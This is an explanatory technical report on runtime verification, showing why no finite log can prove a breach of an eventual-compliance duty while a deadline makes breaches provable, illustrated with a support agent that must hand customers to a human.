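# Eventual compliance and bounded response: which duties to respond can a monitor show to be broken?

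## Duties triggered by a request, and what a log can show

Some duties apply only once somebody makes a request. A clinic has to release medical records when the patient requests them, and a lift has to come when someone presses the button. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement *response* and have studied it for decades, mostly in programs meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems.

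Anyone who supervises such a system sees only what has happened so far, but the duty may concern what happens later. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that works under this limit, checks one actual run of a system against a written requirement, usually with a second program that monitors the run. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that the method suits black boxes because the observer needs no model of how the system works inside.

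Take a company that uses a software agent to answer its customers' messages. A customer may at any time ask for a human, and the agent must then hand the case over to one. The asking is the *request*, r for short, and the handover is *compliance*, or c. Everything else the agent does counts as other work, w. The company could write the duty in two ways:

- Whenever a customer asks for a human, the agent eventually hands the case over.
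- Whenever a customer asks for a human, the agent hands the case over within 10 minutes.

The version with "eventually" is an *eventual-compliance duty*, and the version with the time limit is a *bounded-response duty*. Either duty is *pending* from the request until the agent complies. In this literature, "eventually" means "at some time, however soon or late", without the everyday suggestion of a long wait, so a handover after either two seconds or two years fulfils the eventual-compliance duty.

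### Traces, properties and monitors

An *event* is one thing that the observer records, together with the time it happened. A *trace* is the whole sequence of events in a run, and it may be infinite. A *prefix* is any finite beginning of a trace, and the *log* is the prefix that the observer has. Leucker and Schallhart call a trace a run and a prefix an execution. Many writers list the successive states of a program instead of events, and the definitions below work for either.

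No support agent runs for ever, so the use of infinite traces needs justification. The observer does not know in advance when the run will stop, and an infinite trace leaves the future open without requiring a guess at its length. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend the same choice for monitoring because the behaviour carries on and only the observation of it is finite. For a program that does halt, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the last state for ever, so that every run is infinite. This convention causes problems when requests are still unanswered at the real end of a run, so those requests need separate treatment.

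A *property* is a set of traces. The eventual-compliance duty, for instance, is the set of all traces in which the agent complies with every request at some time. Defining a duty this way separates acceptable whole traces from unacceptable ones and leaves out everything else, such as why the agent delayed or whether the customer minded. Two rules with different wording are the same property if they allow exactly the same traces.

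Leucker and Schallhart define a *monitor* as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". They call it online monitoring when the device reads each event as it arrives, and offline monitoring when it reads a stored log afterwards. The possible verdicts here are *satisfied*, *violated* and *inconclusive*.

The third verdict lets a monitor meet two requirements set by Leucker and Schallhart. The monitor must not report "satisfied" or "violated" while some continuation of the log would still lead to a different verdict (impartiality), and once every continuation leads to the same verdict, it must report that verdict (anticipation). Suppose the rule is that the agent never discloses a customer's password. As long as the agent has disclosed none, "violated" is wrong and "satisfied" is premature, because the next event may break the rule. A monitor with only those two verdicts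 would have to give a misleading one.

Each complete trace either satisfies the property or violates it. Amjad and colleagues therefore treat the inconclusive verdict as the absence of a truth value rather than a third one. It means that the prefix seen so far does not settle whether the complete trace will satisfy the property.

### The two duties as formulas

Temporal logic is propositional logic with extra symbols for time. Linear temporal logic, the version used here, treats the future as a single line of moments, and three of its symbols are enough to express the two duties. The box □ means "now and at every later moment". The diamond ◇ means "at some time from now on". A diamond with a limit, ◇≤d, means "at some time within the next d time units". The arrow → is the usual "if … then".

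The eventual-compliance duty comes out as

□(r → ◇c)

Read aloud: at every moment, if a request occurs, then compliance occurs at that moment or at some later one. With a limit of 10 minutes, the bounded-response duty is

□(r → ◇≤10 c)

In words, whenever a request occurs, compliance occurs within 10 minutes. Engineers write the same kind of requirement for machines. *Bounded Response*, an entry in a collection of specification patterns, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units whenever it starts to assume a malfunction.

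To state the exact truth conditions, we number the events of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write t(i) for the time of event i.

- ◇c is true at position i if c occurs at some position j ≥ i.
- ◇≤d c is true at position i if c occurs at some position j ≥ i with t(j) − t(i) ≤ d.
- □φ is true at position i if φ is true at every position j ≥ i.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

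If no customer asks for a human, both formulas are true, because the "if" part never applies. A handover before the request does not count, because the diamond does not cover earlier moments. A handover exactly 10 minutes after the request is in time. Because the box covers every moment, each request starts its own 10-minute limit, whatever happened to earlier requests.

The formulas also do not match each request to its own handover. If two customers ask at minutes 0 and 2 and the agent makes a single handover at minute 5, both formulas are true of both requests, although one customer may still be waiting. To detect this, a company has to label the events by customer and write one formula for each customer. The problem does not arise in the example log below, because the agent deals with the earlier request before the later one comes in.

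Any trace that satisfies the 10-minute formula also satisfies the "eventually" formula, but a trace with a handover after 11 minutes satisfies only the "eventually" formula. If a customer asks for a human and the agent then does other work forever, the resulting trace r, w, w, w, … breaks the eventual-compliance duty. However, that trace is infinite, so no observer will ever have all of it.

### Safety and liveness

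The standard way of sorting properties began with a problem about proofs. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving that an ordinary program stops and that it gives no wrong answer when it does. As Lamport later recalled, few programs that run several processes at once are supposed to stop, so Floyd's two properties had to be generalised.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, from *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen. He took the two names from Petri nets, a diagrammatic model of concurrent systems, and warned in a footnote that they have different meanings there. He separated the two kinds because they require different proof techniques. One proves a safety property by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program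 preserves, whereas proving a liveness property requires showing that the program makes progress.

*An introduction to model checking* (2008) uses a lift to contrast safety with liveness. The safety example is that the lift never passes a floor with a pending request, and the liveness example is that it eventually serves every request.

Lamport's 1977 definitions were informal. He defined safety formally in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985. Both definitions are clearest when stated in terms of a prefix that already decides whether a property holds. Let P be a property, Σ the set of possible events, Σ* the set of finite sequences of events, and Σω the set of infinite ones. Where events carry times, the events in a continuation must have later times than those in the prefix.

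- A finite sequence x in Σ* is a *bad prefix* for P if xy is outside P for every continuation y in Σω.
- A finite sequence x in Σ* is a *good prefix* for P if xy is in P for every continuation y in Σω.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) uses the rule that a system receives only messages that someone has sent. Once the system receives a message that nobody sent, the sequence up to that point is a bad prefix, because nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. If the requirement is only that the support agent hands over at least one case, the sequence up to the first handover is a good prefix, because the requirement is met whatever happens later. Many prefixes are neither good nor bad.

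Safety and liveness differ in how they quantify over bad prefixes:

- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a *liveness property* if no finite sequence is a bad prefix for P. In other words, for every x in Σ* there is some y in Σω such that xy is in P.

Under the safety definition, if a trace breaks the property, there is an identifiable point at which the breach became irreparable. Under the liveness definition, every finite history has some continuation that satisfies the property, though the continuation may differ from one history to the next. The "good thing" that liveness requires does not have to be a single event. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so no single moment completes it.

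Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, construct monitors that output "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good prefix and "inconclusive" on everything else. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and the monitor outputs "violated" as soon as it reaches the shortest bad prefix of a trace. A log therefore proves a breach of a duty only if it is a bad prefix for that duty, and no log can prove a breach of a duty that has no bad prefixes.

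A property can be neither safety nor liveness. For example, suppose the agent must eventually hand the case over and must send the customer only holding messages until then. Nothing the agent does later can repair a premature answer, so this rule has bad prefixes and is not a liveness property. A trace in which the agent sends holding messages forever and never hands the case over also breaks the rule, but none of its prefixes is bad, so the rule is not a safety property either. It combines a safety property, that no other message comes before the handover, with a liveness property, that the handover comes.

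Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both parts. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is easy to follow without it.

Given P, let S be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, and it is a safety property because any trace outside S has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. Let L consist of the traces in P together with all the traces outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, so the two sets intersect in exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence x has a continuation in L. If x is not a bad prefix for P, some continuation of x is in P and therefore in L. If x is a bad prefix for P, every continuation of x is outside S and therefore in L.

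For a supervisor, the theorem means that any duty about single traces, however complicated its wording, has two parts. Every breach of the first part shows up in some finite log, but no finite log by itself can show a breach of the second. Either part may be trivial. The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the set of all traces. Nobody can break that duty, because a breach of a safety property requires a bad prefix and a liveness property has none.

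### A log to test the two duties on

The support agent has been at work for 25 minutes, and this is the complete record of what it did in that time.

| Minute | Event | Request pending afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | request (r) | yes |
| 3 | other work (w) | yes |
| 7 | compliance (c) | no |
| 10 | request (r) | yes |
| 14 | other work (w) | yes |
| 18 | other work (w) | yes |
| 25 | other work (w) | yes |

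The log stops at minute 25. The customer who asked for a human at minute 0 waited 7 minutes for one. The customer who asked at minute 10 was still waiting 15 minutes later, when the log stopped, and the agent had done three other pieces of work in that time. The log doesn't show whether the run ended at minute 25 or only the recording did.

A supervisor reading the log now has to decide whether the agent has broken a duty to comply eventually, and whether it has broken a duty to comply within 10 minutes.

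## Why no finite log can prove a breach of "eventually comply"

When the log stops at minute 25, one customer has been waiting for a human for 15 minutes. If the agent only has to hand the case over eventually, this log does not prove a breach, and a log showing a 15-year wait would not prove one either.

### The proof

A log proves a breach only if it is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of it satisfies the duty. One continuation that satisfies the duty is therefore enough to show that a log does not prove a breach. The following steps construct such a continuation for any finite log.

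1. Take any finite log x, with any number of requests in it, answered or unanswered.
2. Add one compliance, c, at some time after the last event of x.
3. After that, add other work for ever (w, w, w, …) and no further requests.
4. Look at each request in the resulting infinite trace. All of them are in x, because steps 2 and 3 added none, so the c from step 2 comes after every one of them.
5. The trace therefore satisfies □(r → ◇c), and x is not a bad prefix.

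These steps work for any x, so the duty has no bad prefixes, which makes it a liveness property. For the example log, they add a handover at minute 26. The customer has then waited 16 minutes, and the agent has fulfilled the duty.

A finite log also cannot prove that the agent has fulfilled the duty. Any finite log x can continue with one new request and then other work forever. The agent never answers that request, so the trace breaks the duty and x is not a good prefix. This applies even to the log at minute 7, when the agent had answered the only request so far.

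Amjad and colleagues prove that a finite log can show neither a breach of the duty nor compliance with it. They continue an arbitrary prefix in two ways, once with only requests, which breaks the duty, and once with only acknowledgements, which satisfies it. They conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property, which is right as long as a monitor's verdicts are final. An impartial monitor would output "inconclusive" after every event for as long as it ran. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that any other verdict could turn out wrong, because a later request that nobody grants would contradict "satisfied" and a later grant would contradict "violated".

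The continuation in steps 2 and 3 differs between logs only in its times. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) uses the term *uniform liveness* for properties that have one continuation that works after every log. A supervisor can therefore know before the first event that no log of this agent will prove a breach.

At minute 7, the log proved that the agent had complied with the request of minute 0. But no log can prove that the agent will never comply with some request, or that it will comply with all requests.

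### An agent that always postpones

Suppose a customer asks for a human at minute 0, and once a minute the agent's program either hands the case over or puts it off. A slow agent is programmed to hand the case over at minute n, for some fixed number n. A postponing agent puts the case off forever. If no other customer asks, the slow agent fulfils the duty and the postponing agent breaks it.

At minute 60, the postponing agent has the same log as a slow agent with n = 61. That slow agent has complied by minute 1,000, but the postponing agent then has the same log as a slow agent with n = 1,001, which has not yet complied. So at every finite time, the postponing agent has the same log as some agent that will comply.

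Each slow agent complies at its own minute n, so it matches the postponing agent only until then. A supervisor who waits long enough will see any given slow agent comply, but no amount of waiting will show that the postponing agent will never comply.

The postponing agent also does not break the duty at any particular minute. If it puts the case off at minute 40, it can still hand it over at minute 41, and the same is true of any other minute. Only the whole infinite series of postponements breaks the duty.

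Operating system schedulers, which decide which of several processes runs next, show the same pattern. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, describe the usual requirement, weak fairness, as a ban on postponing a step forever when a process is ready to take it. A scheduler cannot violate this ban in any finite number of decisions, however long it keeps one process waiting.

In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) imagine a "ghost monitor" that keeps a list of the truth values a property could still turn out to have. The list starts with both "true" and "false", and for a liveness property the monitor can never remove "true".

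The ghost monitor would keep both values on its list for ever if it were attached to the postponing agent. It would do the same with a slow agent, even after the handover, because another customer might still ask and get no answer. A more powerful monitor would not solve the problem, because the ghost monitor is imaginary and can already have unlimited computing power.

### The four premises

The proof depends on four premises, and dropping any of them changes the result:

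- The wait is unlimited.
- The run may go on for ever.
- Every continuation is possible.
- The observer has only the log and must give a certain verdict.

Step 4 of the proof relies on compliance counting however late it comes. If the wait is limited, the added c may come too late. With a 10-minute limit, for example, nothing the agent did after minute 25 could undo the breach, because the customer would already have waited 15 minutes.

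Steps 2 and 3 assume that more events can follow the log. If the support agent's run ended at minute 25, no more events can follow, and the request stays unanswered. To conclude this, a supervisor would need to know that the run itself ended, not just the recording, and the example log does not show that.

The proof assumes that every continuation is possible, but to rule out bad prefixes it needs only that the agent can still comply after any log and that the requests can then stop. Even this weaker assumption fails if, for example, a patient asks a clinic for her records and the clinic then shreds the only copy. The formula still allows a continuation in which the clinic releases the records next week, but this can no longer happen, and a supervisor who knows that can report a breach.

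A supervisor can also use knowledge of the agent's program to show that the agent will comply. If engineers have proved that the program always hands the case over, no possible continuation breaks the duty, so the supervisor can report "satisfied" before the first customer writes.

In both examples the supervisor relies on facts about the clinic or the program that are not in the log, which is why the last premise limits the observer to the log. An observer who has no way of knowing that a continuation is impossible cannot rule it out.

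Even an open refusal does not prove a breach. Suppose the agent writes to the customer that it will never hand the case over. The supervisor then has good reason to expect a breach, but the message counts as other work, and a handover can still follow it. If the company wants a refusal itself to count as a breach, it has to write that into the rule.

The last premise also requires certainty. A supervisor who may estimate probabilities can conclude more about a customer who has waited for 15 years, and so can a monitor that may revise its verdicts. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, work out what monitors gain from being able to revise their verdicts. For the eventual-compliance duty, such a monitor can output "true" whenever no request is pending and "false" whenever one is. On the example log, it outputs "false" from minute 0, "true" at minute 7, and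 "false" from minute 10 onwards.

The monitor outputs "true" infinitely often if the agent fulfils the duty, and only "false" from some point on if the agent breaks it. The complete series of verdicts therefore shows whether the agent fulfilled the duty. But a supervisor who sees "false" at minute 25 does not know whether another "true" will follow, so the monitor has not proved a breach.

### A duty with no trigger, and a duty with a point of no return

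A breach would be impossible to prove even if the duty did not depend on a request. Suppose the company requires only that the agent hand over some case some day, whether or not anybody asks. The formula is then ◇c. This duty has no bad prefixes either, because any log can continue with a handover. Unlike the eventual-compliance duty, it has a good prefix as soon as the first handover occurs.

The unlimited wait therefore makes a breach unprovable, with or without a trigger. The trigger also makes fulfilment unprovable, because new requests can keep coming. If the company knew that only one customer would ever ask, and only once, a handover after that request would prove that it had fulfilled its duty.

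The term "liveness" obscures this difference because it has more than one definition. Amjad and colleagues point out that properties like ◇c, which a finite prefix can always confirm when they are true, could offer another way to formalize Lamport's "something good happens", and van Glabbeek has used "liveness" in that sense. The eventual-compliance duty is a liveness property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, which this report follows, but not under van Glabbeek's.

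Now suppose the agent can also close a case, an event written k, and the rule is that it must hand the case over before closing it. This takes one more symbol from temporal logic, U for "until". The formula p U q means that q occurs at some time and p holds at every moment before that. With ¬k for "no closing", the new duty is

□(r → (¬k U c))

The log r, w, k is a bad prefix for this duty, because a handover after the closing does not count. Like the earlier rule about holding messages, the duty is still not a safety property, because the trace r, w, w, w, … breaks it but has no bad prefix.

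Manna and Pnueli separate the two ways of failing p U q by splitting it into ◇q and a weaker formula, "p unless q", which does not require q ever to occur. In their words, the weaker formula means that "we have not lost yet the chance" of satisfying p U q. A supervisor can prove from a log that the agent has lost its chance to comply, but not that the agent will keep that chance forever and never take it.

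When the case is closed, the log alone is enough to show a breach, because the rule itself makes closing final. The clinic's rule has no such point of no return, so after the records are shredded, the supervisor also needs to know that no other copy exists.

Someone else's action can also end the agent's chance to comply. Henzinger and colleagues describe a rule that no request may follow another without a grant in between. A log that contains a second request while the first is pending is then a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property even though it mentions no clock. However, it is a poor substitute for the eventual-compliance duty, because if nobody makes a second request, the first customer can wait forever without any breach of the rule. A deadline also ends the agent's chance to comply, but it arrives whether or not anybody does anything.

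### A deadline that exists but that nobody states

A company might not want to commit itself to 10 minutes or to any other number, but might still require that some limit exist. The duty is then that there is a number d such that the agent complies with every request within d minutes:

for some d, □(r → ◇≤d c)

The order of the words matters because under the eventual-compliance duty each request has its own finite wait, while under the duty with an unstated deadline a single d has to cover all the requests in the trace.

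The duty with an unstated deadline is stricter than eventual compliance. Suppose the first customer waits 1 minute, the second 2 minutes, the third 3 minutes, and so on for ever. Every customer reaches a human, so the agent fulfils the eventual-compliance duty. But the agent breaks the duty with the unstated deadline, because whatever deadline of d minutes we choose, customer d + 1 waits longer.

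Alur and Henzinger use the same pattern for two processes, l and r, that share one processor. In the schedule lrllrlllr…, l runs once before r gets its turn, then twice, then three times, and so on. Both processes run infinitely often, so the schedule is fair in the usual sense. But it fails the stricter requirement that Alur and Henzinger call *finitary fairness*, which requires some bound, known or unknown, on how many times in a row the scheduler passes over a ready process.

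No finite log can prove a breach of the stricter duty either. Any finite log can be continued with one compliance and then other work for ever. The resulting trace contains only finitely many requests, each with a finite wait, so it meets the duty with d set to the longest wait. In the example log with a handover added at minute 26, the two customers wait 7 and 16 minutes, and d = 16 covers both. The duty therefore has no bad prefixes. It has no good prefixes either, because any log can also be continued with a request that nobody ever answers.

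A log can still rule out particular deadlines. The example log rules out d = 10, because it shows that the agent does not always comply within 10 minutes. In the trace with waits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the supervisor can rule out one deadline after another. But to prove a breach, the supervisor would have to rule out every deadline, and after any finite time infinitely many remain. An unstated deadline therefore does not help the supervisor prove a breach.

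*Finitary Winning in Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) explains why designers write "eventually". The number of steps a component takes may depend in a complicated way on its input, while the designer only cares that it responds. However, components with no bound on their response time also pass. A companion paper, *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009), adds that a designer often cannot fix a number because nobody knows yet what the system can achieve. Requiring that some bound exist, even an unknown one, at least prevents the response time from growing without limit from one request to the next. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi study a related requirement called *promptness*, in which one bound has to cover all the runs of a system.

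Many real schedulers already meet the stricter requirement. According to Alur and Henzinger, every fair scheduler with finitely many states also satisfies the finitary version. If such a scheduler could pass over a process more times in a row than it has states, it would return to an earlier state while the process was still waiting. It could then repeat that loop forever, which would make it unfair. Alur and Henzinger note that this argument covers only schedulers that do not choose at random.

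For a duty without a trigger, requiring compliance by some unstated deadline d adds nothing to requiring eventual compliance. If the agent ever hands over a case, it does so after some finite time, and that time can serve as d. The two requirements differ only when the agent has to respond repeatedly.

### The duty's place in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy

"Hand over some case some day" and "eventually comply with every request" are both liveness properties, but a log can prove fulfilment of only the first. Manna and Pnueli developed a finer classification that separates them. They start from a set of finite logs that count as good, and define four basic classes by how many prefixes of a trace must belong to that set.

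| Class | Prefixes that must be in the set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | The agent never discloses a password. |
| Guarantee | at least one | The agent hands over some case some day. |
| Recurrence, or response | infinitely many | The agent eventually complies with every request. |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | From some point on, the agent sends no more holding messages. |

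For the eventual-compliance duty, the good prefixes are those with no pending request. If the agent complies with every request, the trace always returns to a moment with nothing pending, so infinitely many prefixes are good. If the agent never complies with some request, every prefix from that request onwards has a pending duty, so only finitely many are good. The monitor with revocable verdicts relies on the same fact, and Henzinger and Saraç prove that the properties a monitor can follow in this way are exactly those in the recurrence class.

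The duty's class also follows from splitting the duty into one property for each position i in the trace: "if event i is a request, compliance occurs at position i or later". When this property is true, a finite log is always enough to confirm it. The log need only extend to event i if that event is not a request, or to the first compliance at or after position i if it is. The agent fulfils the eventual-compliance duty if and only if all these properties are true, so the duty is a *countable intersection* of finitely confirmable properties.

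The example log contains seven events. It confirms the property for six of them and leaves it open for event 3, the request at minute 10, and for all future events, of which there are always infinitely many. Manna and Pnueli prove that the intersection of two guarantee properties is also a guarantee property, and repeating the step extends this to any finite number. A rule that covered only the first hundred events would therefore be a guarantee property. Henzinger and colleagues likewise classify the rule that a grant eventually follows every request as a liveness property that is also a countable intersection of finitely confirmable ones.

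The names of the classes are easy to misunderstand. The 1990 paper uses "recurrence" and includes an apology to readers for changing the names so often. Manna's lecture slides *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (2009) and both papers by Henzinger, Saraç and their colleagues use "response" for the same class. Spot, a software tool for temporal logic, keeps "recurrence".

The term "obligation" is even more misleading. Manna and Pnueli use it for the class of all finite combinations of safety and guarantee properties, built with "and", "or" and "not". They chose the name because a typical member is conditional, such as "if the agent ever discloses a password, it sends a report at some time". This is true if the agent never discloses a password or if it sends a report, and one report is enough however many passwords it discloses. The eventual-compliance duty is an obligation in the everyday sense,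 but it applies anew to each request and is not in the obligation class.

Amjad and colleagues give a short proof of this. They show that if a property is in the obligation class, any log has some finite extension that settles whether the trace satisfies it. No log settles the eventual-compliance duty, so that duty cannot be in the class.

Another proof starts from a result by Henzinger and Saraç. They show that every obligation property has a monitor that outputs only "true" or "false", changes its verdict a limited number of times, and ends on the right one. Suppose the eventual-compliance duty had such a monitor.

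1. Let a customer ask for a human, and let the agent do other work until the monitor outputs "false". It has to do so at some point, because the agent might never comply.
2. Let the agent comply, and then do other work until the monitor outputs "true". It has to do so at some point, because no further request might come.
3. Repeat both steps for ever.

The resulting trace satisfies the duty, since the agent complies with every request. But the monitor changes its verdict infinitely often, so it never settles on "true". No such monitor can exist, so the duty is outside the obligation class.

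The classes also overlap: every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and every obligation property is in both the recurrence (or response) class and the persistence class. A duty in the response class can therefore still have a provable breach, as the ban on disclosing passwords does. For this reason, Spot can report the most precise class for each formula. Of 55 specification patterns collected by Dwyer and colleagues, it places 37 in safety, 12 in recurrence and 2 in obligation.

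## Why a deadline makes a breach provable

If the agent has to hand the case over within 10 minutes, the log that stops at minute 25 proves a breach. The customer asked at minute 10 and should have reached a human by minute 20, so any handover after minute 25 would come too late.

### Bad prefixes for bounded response

The same reasoning works for every limit d. Take any trace that breaks □(r → ◇≤d c).

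1. The trace contains a request, at some position i, with no compliance at or after that position by time t(i) + d.
2. Time passes every finite limit, so some later event j has a time t(j) greater than t(i) + d.
3. Let x be the prefix that ends with event j. It contains the request but no compliance in time for it.
4. Every event in a continuation of x comes after event j, and therefore after the deadline. Compliance at that point is too late for request i.
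5. No continuation of x satisfies the duty, so x is a bad prefix.

Every trace that breaks the duty therefore has a bad prefix, which makes bounded response a safety property. Under the duty to comply eventually, adding one compliance to a log was always enough to repair it, but here that fails for the reason given in step 4. The example log becomes a bad prefix only with its last event. At minute 18 the customer had waited 8 minutes, and a handover at minute 19 would still have fulfilled the duty.

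A monitor still cannot prove from a log that the agent has fulfilled the duty, because another customer could later ask and get no answer. Amara and colleagues likewise find that, for bounded response, a monitor can detect every breach, but no monitor can confirm every trace that satisfies the duty.

A monitor can also confirm compliance if only requests made within a limited period count. If the 10-minute rule covers only customers who ask in the first hour, the last deadline is minute 70 at the latest. By the first event after minute 70, the monitor can tell whether the rule was kept or broken.

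More complicated rules with deadlines also have provable breaches. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study formulas in which every "eventually" and every "until" has a finite time limit, once the formula has been rewritten so that "not" applies only to single events. One of their examples is that whenever a process requests a lock, it acquires the lock within two seconds and releases it exactly one second later. Every trace that breaks such a formula has a bad prefix, however deeply its time limits are nested. The group excludes a rule that requires compliance more than one second after the request but sets no upper limit.

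A supervisor can measure the longest wait instead of testing a single limit. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) gives the corresponding argument for the longest response time in a trace. Once the current wait exceeds some value, the longest wait can never fall back to that value. In the example log, the longest wait so far is 7 minutes at minute 7, 8 minutes at minute 18 and 15 minutes at minute 25. The complete log therefore shows a breach of every deadline shorter than 15 minutes.

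### A monitor that stores one time

A monitor for the 10-minute rule needs to store only one time, called *oldest* here. It is the time of the oldest pending request, and it is empty when no request is pending. For each event, with time t, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. If *oldest* is not empty and t > *oldest* + d, output "violated" and stop.
2. If the event is a compliance, empty *oldest*.
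3. If the event is a request and *oldest* is empty, set *oldest* to t.
4. Output "inconclusive".

With d = 10, the example log produces the following verdicts.

| Minute | Event | Longest current wait | *oldest* afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request (r) | 0 | 0 | inconclusive |
| 3 | other work (w) | 3 | 0 | inconclusive |
| 7 | compliance (c) | 7 | empty | inconclusive |
| 10 | request (r) | 0 | 10 | inconclusive |
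| 14 | other work (w) | 4 | 10 | inconclusive |
| 18 | other work (w) | 8 | 10 | inconclusive |
| 25 | other work (w) | 15 | 10 | violated |

The monitor must compare the times before it empties *oldest*. If the event at minute 25 had been a handover, emptying *oldest* first would have deleted the only evidence that the handover was late.

The verdict "violated" is always correct, because any compliance after the stored request would have emptied *oldest*. The monitor is also *violation-complete*, meaning that it catches every breach. Suppose some request gets no compliance within d. When that request arrives, *oldest* either already holds an earlier time or takes the time of the new request. No compliance empties it before the deadline, so the first event after the deadline makes the monitor report a breach, unless it has already reported one.

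The monitor needs to store only the time of the oldest pending request, because that request has the earliest deadline and one act of compliance discharges all pending requests. Suppose customers ask at minutes 0, 2 and 5. A handover at minute 9 is in time for the first request, so it is also in time for the other two. If no handover comes by minute 10, the agent has broken the duty, whatever happens to the other two requests. The monitor doesn't need the times 2 and 5 in either case, and it would need no more memory for three thousand customers.

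Step 1 uses > because a handover exactly at the deadline is in time. Amara and colleagues allow several events to have the same time, so a handover at minute 20 could still follow other work at minute 20. In a log with at most one event at each moment, other work at minute 20 would already make the prefix bad, and the monitor could report the breach at that event.

### When the monitor has to store more

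The single stored time is no longer enough if compliance can also come too early. Suppose the company wants the agent to spend at least 5 minutes on the problem itself, so that the handover has to come between 5 and 10 minutes after the request:

□(r → ◇[5,10] c)

Customers ask at minutes 0 and 4, and the agent makes a handover at minute 6. This discharges the request from minute 0, but it comes only 2 minutes after the request from minute 4, which still needs a handover between minutes 9 and 14. A monitor that emptied *oldest* at minute 6 would miss the later request.

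After a handover, the requests from the last 5 minutes are still pending, and the monitor needs the time of the oldest one. Because a handover can come at any time, the monitor has to store the time of each recent request separately. If there is no limit on how many customers can ask within 5 minutes, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

Amara and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that bounded response cannot in general be monitored with bounded memory, but it can when the permitted interval starts at 0 and includes 0. They add that bounded memory is also enough in the other cases under *bounded variability*, the assumption that only a limited number of events can occur per unit of time.

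The need for memory is clearest when the response must come at an exact time. Ouaknine and Worrell consider the rule that a b must occur exactly one time unit after every a. In their example, a occurs at 0.3 and 0.8, and b at 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8. The b at 1.3 matches the first a, the b at 1.8 matches the second, and the b at 0.5 matches neither. The automaton that checks the rule starts a separate thread, with its own clock value, at every a.

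Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, avoid the problem by counting time in whole steps. Their countdown timers start at a set duration and go down by one at every step. Several timers with the same duration can run at once, but d + 1 timers are enough for each duration d. A limit of 50 steps then needs a few timers instead of 50 separate states for the possible remaining waits.

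The monitor also needs more memory if it has to match each handover to a particular customer. If the log labels events by customer, the monitor can store one time per waiting customer and delete it when that customer reaches a human. If customers ask at minutes 0 and 2 and only the first reaches a human, the monitor reports a breach at the first event after minute 12.

The list of waiting customers covers at most the 10 minutes before the latest event, because an older unanswered request would already have led to the verdict "violated". But its length depends on how many customers ask in those 10 minutes.

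### Late answers and missing answers

An agent that meets the deadline also complies eventually, so one that breaks the eventual-compliance duty also breaks the bounded-response duty, whatever the value of d. A deadline monitor therefore detects every request that the agent never answers, provided the log continues past the deadline.

For example, if the customer asks for a handover at minute 0, the limit is 10 minutes, and the agent postpones it once a minute, the monitor outputs "violated" at minute 11.

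The slow agent that hands the case over at minute 61 gets the same verdict at the same minute, although it fulfils the eventual-compliance duty. The verdict proves only that the agent missed the deadline, not that it will never comply. A longer deadline does not solve this, since for any limit of d minutes there is a slow agent that complies at minute d + 1. A supervisor who uses the deadline monitor to find requests that will never be answered will miss none of them, but will also get false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on d.

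A late response can be as bad as none. Heim and Dimitrova describe an office building whose front door must be locked at night, unlocked otherwise, and opened eventually if there is a fire. A program that generates a controller from these rules can produce one that satisfies them all but waits until morning to open the door when a fire breaks out at night. A deadline of a few minutes would make that delay a breach, and would also show that the rule about locking the door at night needs an exception.

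Deadlines for successive stages can also be added together. *Bounded Response* lists the rule that if one event always leads to a second within one time limit, and the second always leads to a third within another, then the first leads to the third within the sum of the two limits. For example, if the agent passes every request to a dispatcher within 10 minutes and the dispatcher finds a human within 5, the customer reaches a human within 15 minutes. If both stages only have to happen eventually, the customer reaches a human eventually, but nobody can calculate a limit on the total wait.

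The reverse does not hold, because a customer can reach a human within 15 minutes even if the agent spends 12 minutes on its own stage. A company that wants to know which stage caused a delay therefore needs a monitor for each stage.

### Why time has to pass every limit

Step 2 of the proof assumes that some event comes after the deadline. An infinite trace doesn't guarantee this, because infinitely many events can fit into a finite time. Suppose a customer asks at minute 10 and the agent does other work at minutes 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, halving the gap each time. The times get closer to 20 but never reach it.

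This trace contains no handover, so it breaks the 10-minute rule. Yet none of its prefixes is bad, because after each event the agent still has time to comply before minute 20. If traces like this were possible, bounded response would not be a safety property.

Computer scientists call such traces *Zeno* traces, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite distance into infinitely many parts. *Time divergence* excludes them. A trace is time-divergent if, for every number x, some event in the trace occurs after time x.

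Amara and colleagues assume time divergence because their monitors would otherwise miss some breaches. After each request, a monitor checks whether compliance comes within the limit, and it must eventually finish this check. Time divergence guarantees that some event comes after the limit. Times never decrease, so all later events are also past the limit and the monitor can safely end the check.

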